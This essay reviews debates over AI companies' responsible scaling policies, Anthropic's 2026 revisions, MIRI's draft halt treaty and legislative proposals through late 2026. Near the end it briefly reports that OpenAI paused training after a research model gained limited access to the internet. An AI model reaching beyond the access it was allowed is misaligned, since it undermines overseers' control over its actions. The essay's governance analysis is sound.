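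This definition is a capability threshold that someone would have to apply before the system was finished, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting the precursors of superintelligence. To decide which precursors are dangerous, a regulator would probably need evaluations much like the ones companies developed for their RSPs. Even here, then, METR's hope that the policies would give governments a starting point is partly fulfilled. Under the bill, however, a company could no longer decide for itself how to respond to an alarming result.

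The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures. A separate amendment, on which ControlAI advised, would let ministers order British data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. Just over ten MPs support it.

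Even if the bill passed, it would cover Google DeepMind's laboratories in London but not a training run in Texas. Most of its value would come from the duty to negotiate. ControlAI has also been working on other legislatures, and by March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a provision that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules. Companies would have to wait for the rules before they scaled, which is the order the critics of RSPs wanted. Out-Law thought the American proposal was unlikely to make progress either, since the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favored AI development.

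### Soares's reversed default

The UK government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". MIRI's objection to RSPs began when Nate Soares of MIRI assessed the request and most of the answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical progress toward smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. He gave every company an F, though he thought Anthropic's policy was the best and OpenAI's close behind.

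Soares was more favorable to stating conditions for a pause, which he called good as a first step toward not advancing at all. He thought tests for dangerous capabilities were at least harmless and might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. But he objected to the default in an RSP, under which a company scales unless it observes certain warning signs. He would have found the situation much less dire if developers had promised not to advance unless certain signs showed that they really needed to.

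Anthropic's 2023 policy and Soares's rule give the same result when the tests work perfectly, but opposite results when evaluators miss a model's dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's policy, training continues because the tests found no danger. Under Soares's rule, the same test result would not be enough to proceed, and the company would remain stopped until someone made a positive case for continuing. Soares's rule therefore protects against dangers nobody has thought to test for, which Campos had complained that RSPs ignored.

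Soares did not specify which signs would show a need to scale, however, and a company would be tempted to cite its rivals. "We really need to scale, because a less careful company is about to overtake us" would satisfy the wording, though it is the same justification as the white knight clause. The strictness of a reversed default therefore depends on who judges the need.

This may be why most of his recommendations were for governments. He wanted them to limit computing power and capabilities, bring AI chips into monitored central locations, halt the development of better chips indefinitely, and commission independent risk assessments. A panel of actuaries would estimate how much danger each company posed, and in theory the company would pay the resulting premium to the people it endangered. He also wanted governments to have a plan in case test results led the leading companies to announce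 that they could not safely proceed while small research groups were not far behind. Soares thought the companies would probably be unable to fix the problems they found, and he hadn't seen others discuss what anyone would do then.

Soares also did not share Hubinger's hope that the law would eventually let companies scale once they could show that a model was safe. He doubted that companies or regulators would be able to tell how much progress researchers had made on alignment. He was tempted by a rule requiring developers to show that they understood their models, but he thought it mostly not worth pursuing and would have dropped it if it got in the way of a complete and lasting halt.

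### MIRI's change of strategy and its draft treaty

MIRI had already begun to reorganize around this view. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in January 2024 that the institute had changed its strategy in 2023, and that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI expected the alignment field to progress too slowly to prevent human extinction, but the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public much more willing to discuss that possibility, which offered "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act. MIRI wanted the major powers to agree to halt frontier AI development until people's understanding of the systems had changed drastically and they could keep the systems out of reckless hands. Later in 2024, it said more bluntly that its communications aimed to persuade those powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

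Bourgon posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most readers welcomed it. One predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would discourage people from technical research. Bourgon has since testified at the Canadian parliament's hearings on AI risk, alongside Miotti and Leahy.

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty that spells out what a halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. People could keep using existing AI systems.

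Verification would depend mainly on chips, because they are easier to track than ideas. Only a few factories can make the advanced ones, so inspectors could track them from production. Anyone owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to declare it and keep it in a monitored facility. This threshold is reasonably consistent with the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might achieve 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could do little harm by itself.

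Better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit, since developers could get a more dangerous model out of the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. Such a ban is much harder to police, and the drafters relied on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, intelligence agencies and inspections at short notice. If a country built AI in defiance of the treaty, the coalition could begin with sanctions and go as far as sabotaging or destroying its data centers. The drafters believed the scheme would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

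### What a halt would need from governments

Critics of RSPs complained that the policies relied on later government action, but MIRI's treaty relies on far more of it. Anthropic could adopt an RSP quickly and on its own, and a single legislature could later make it compulsory. A halt would require rival powers to agree, open their data centers to inspectors, restrain their own scientists and be ready to use force against countries outside the agreement. One respondent to Leahy and Gabe argued that calling on AI companies to pause was not enough, because chips and algorithms would go on improving, and that a sufficient request would be more like asking Nvidia and its manufacturer to mostly shut down.

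The same commenter roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35% overall, 25% if the US president ordered a pause in scaling in 2024, and 5% if a law that year created a good regulatory agency with RSP-like rules. A worldwide pause of ten years or more that also covered hardware would lower it to 3%. By these estimates, the law removes 30 percentage points of risk and the worldwide pause removes 32. A campaigner who could work for only one should therefore choose the pause only if it is at least 94% as likely to succeed as the law, which seems unlikely.

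Someone who shared Soares's doubts about regulators would use different numbers. If officials could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one, RSP-like rules might reduce the risk only from 35% to 30%, and the pause would be the better goal even if it were one-sixth as likely to succeed. The disagreement is therefore as much about whether an RSP would work as law as about what is politically possible. The commenter said the estimates were not well considered. The estimates also reflect that a world capable of agreeing on a ten-year pause would probably be doing other sensible things, so the 32-point reduction is not due to the pause alone.

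The critics' more direct reply is that they objected only to companies scaling before governments act, never to needing governments. If the law never comes, a company with an RSP will have spent the intervening years making more dangerous models, which a company that stopped scaling would have avoided.

But the reply depends on the companies stopping if asked, which the critics themselves did not expect. Without a law, ControlAI and MIRI have no more power to prevent scaling in the meantime than METR had. One careful company might stop alone, but then Soares's own question about the brink applies, since the others would not be far behind. Leahy and Gabe answered that if researchers all said openly that AGI progress should stop, they could begin to coordinate against the companies that kept racing, and would gain more time than any scaling policy could. They did not estimate how much time,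 or how many companies would have to agree to stop before anyone was safer.

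## Whether RSPs helped or replaced regulation: Zvi Mowshowitz's question and Anthropic's 2026 revision

ControlAI campaigned against RSPs as an obstacle to regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and shares much of the group's fear of extinction, was less sure. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, he concluded that RSPs would be good if they made adequate regulation easier to pass, but that if governments mostly accepted them in place of regulation, the harm would probably outweigh whatever they achieved inside companies.

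Mowshowitz admired Anthropic's financial preparations for a pause, but shared the doubt of some LessWrong readers that the company's first policy would ever force one. He also wanted outsiders to oversee changes that loosened a policy, but not those that tightened one.

Mowshowitz drew part of his argument from Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher who had answered Karnofsky's 2023 essay. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to fight an improvement because it did not go far enough. Wasil replied that an improvement can still do harm. It can entrench a wrong idea, in this case that companies should keep going until someone proves a model is highly dangerous, and it can use up a short period of political attention on something weak.

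Karnofsky has since explained why this worries him less. He doesn't believe disaster is almost certain unless humanity adopts far better safety measures than anyone is planning, so he looks for steps that reduce the risk a little. But even someone who takes this view has to consider how a weak law affects the chances of a strong one. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% with no law, 18% with a weak law and 5% with a strong one, and a strong law has a 30% chance of passing if no weak one passes first. Without the weak law, the overall risk is 15.5%. Passing the weak law reduces that risk only if the strong law still has more than about a 19% chance of passing afterward.

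### What the new laws require

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, California, New York and the European Union had each adopted rules that resembled an RSP. Williams and Freund describe AI companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

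The EU's Code of Practice goes further. A company that signs it promises to continue developing a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, so the promise covers training as well as release. But the company makes that judgment itself. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives the Commission power over the European market, but not clearly over a training run.

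As METR had hoped, legislatures started from company practice, but they left out the pause. None of these rules gives officials a clear power to halt a model's training because the model looks dangerous. Karnofsky agrees that governments have not come close to requiring pauses or ambitious safeguards, although he thinks much of the most promising regulation consists of requiring companies to "have an RSP-ish policy."

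A law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gets weaker when companies weaken those frameworks. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so its 2026 revision did not automatically change what a state could enforce. But companies still write most of the limits they must follow under these laws, which is close to the frame Wasil worried about.

Most other government activity up to December 2026 consists of proposals and declarations. In the US Congress, the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is at one extreme. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic circulated a milder draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

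In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Three years after Sunak spoke at Bletchley about binding rules, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

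### Version 3.0 and the reversed competitor clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in May 2025, still required the company to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this requirement. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

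For each capability threshold, version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for models that could help someone with a basic technical education make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, because Anthropic expects its existing ASL-3 protections to meet the industry standard. They differ much more for models that could do the work of a large research team, where Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It wrote that it could not commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, and that they would probably be best implemented by third parties governing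 all the leading developers.

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains whether and why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The goals seem to lead to some safety work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic does not have to stop training if it misses a goal.

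Anthropic also reversed the logic of its competitor clause. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version still started from the strict standard, but Williams and Freund explain that it broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

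Version 3.0 starts from the weaker list. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic promises to delay such a model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Suppose Anthropic is about to build such a model but cannot tell how close its main rival is or how good the rival's safeguards are. Under the second version, Anthropic would have to meet its own standard unless it concluded that the rival was about to cross the threshold unprotected. Under version 3.0, it has no duty to delay, because it lacks both kinds of evidence. Anthropic wrote that in many cases it would not have enough information to tell whether the clause applied. The revision therefore changed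 the default under uncertainty from waiting to going ahead, the opposite of the change Soares had asked for.

The duty to lobby also changed. If Anthropic now justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, its Risk Report must describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This adds scrutiny, but Anthropic could comply by reporting that it had done very little. Williams and Freund thought a company that believed in the collective action problem should have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic did.

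Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added a statement, which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no commitment requires it. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair, since it was already free to pause voluntarily. Another revision let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

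Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated research twice. Under the July wording, AI tools that greatly speed up research do not trigger the threshold if other factors slow progress by the same amount. The definition may be reasonable, but the board approved such changes without the outside oversight Mowshowitz had wanted in 2023.

### The dispute over a broken promise

Mowshowitz responded on 1 April 2026 with *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026). "The experiment is over," he wrote, and he thought it was better to admit this than to pretend the experiment was working. From then on, he would treat Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. But he credited RSPs with modestly stronger safeguards at Anthropic, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the appearance of such frameworks in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. His list of disappointments, based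 partly on Anthropic's own account, included the lack of agreement about how dangerous models were and government action that was "painfully slow at best".

In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic's RSP contained any real condition that would make the company stop. Hubinger told another critic who raised this doubt that the conditions were "very clear", and that it was hard to take the rest of his or her argument seriously. After the 2026 revision, Habryka said that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast.

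Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining where the policy drew its lines, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. This is literally correct, but someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know whether it really will. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely supported Habryka. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism.

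More importantly for Mowshowitz's question, Hubinger also conceded that his case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he said was now extremely unlikely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, made the most direct accusation that RSPs had displaced regulation. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to impose hard rules. Thomas answered that the commitments were meant to get if-then rules into law by showing that they worked. He thought this had failed because political will changed, few other companies adopted the substance, and precise thresholds proved very hard to specify years in advance. He saw some success in the failure to specify thresholds, because a voluntary trial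 had exposed a bad idea before any government was locked into it.

Thomas addressed what Anthropic intended, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was also asking about the effect. A company can sincerely want a law and still give legislators a reason to delay it. But Ó hÉigeartaigh did not name a bill that failed, or an official who backed down, because of an RSP.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. He defended the change mainly by pointing to the old policy's next levels, which would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect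 would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years.

He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgment, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have dire consequences for the business. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that no single threshold would be crossed both early enough to prevent the danger and late enough to convince the world of it. He expected a company that paused alone to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit.

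This is a strong argument against the old policy, but it also supports the people who never trusted that policy. According to Karnofsky, the commitment might have forced a long pause within about two years, and Anthropic removed it before it could do so.

### Whether the policies caused the delay

Campos doubted that governments would pass a law and fix its flaws before the risks rose, and so far he has been largely right. That does not show that RSPs held back legislation, because governments might have done just as little, or less, without them.

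California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, offers some evidence on each side. Anthropic, which had the best-known RSP, asked legislators in a July 2024 letter to narrow the state's power to act against developers before any harm had occurred. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it anyway. But Meta, which had no RSP at the time, also opposed the bill, so companies did not need an RSP to resist regulation.

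RSPs may also have drawn effort away from campaigns for stricter laws. Habryka's impression was that plans built on tests and conditional commitments had taken up around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding, though another participant thought he was overstating it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political support for limiting the size of training runs, so he thought the past three years were worse news for campaigns to pause AI immediately than for RSPs. Habryka had never expected much support for a slowdown, and thought there was now about as much as he had predicted in 2023, or slightly more. Neither could observe what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for a pause from the start.

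Two pauses at OpenAI complicate the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was suspending some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. No law compelled either pause. But OpenAI decided for itself when to end the second, and it lasted eleven days, whereas Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years.

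Anthropic followed on 30 November. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with the company's safety progress. Most reports, including Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described a delayed release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) instead described a delay in training. The difference matters because a company that only postpones a release can keep scaling in the meantime.

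According to Johnson, Amodei also called for federal pauses in AI training. He devoted part of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) to principles for legislation. These positions are closer to what the critics had wanted from him in 2023 than his Bletchley speech was. They also give some support to the view that a company with an RSP can come to advocate binding limits, although Anthropic had by then spent three years scaling without the kind of law he was requesting.

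In April, Mowshowitz had written that he saw more hope in a company taking a stand now than in a promise to take one later. He had also pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A six-week pause is probably too short to count. Investors also did not seem to expect it to cost Anthropic much, since the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).
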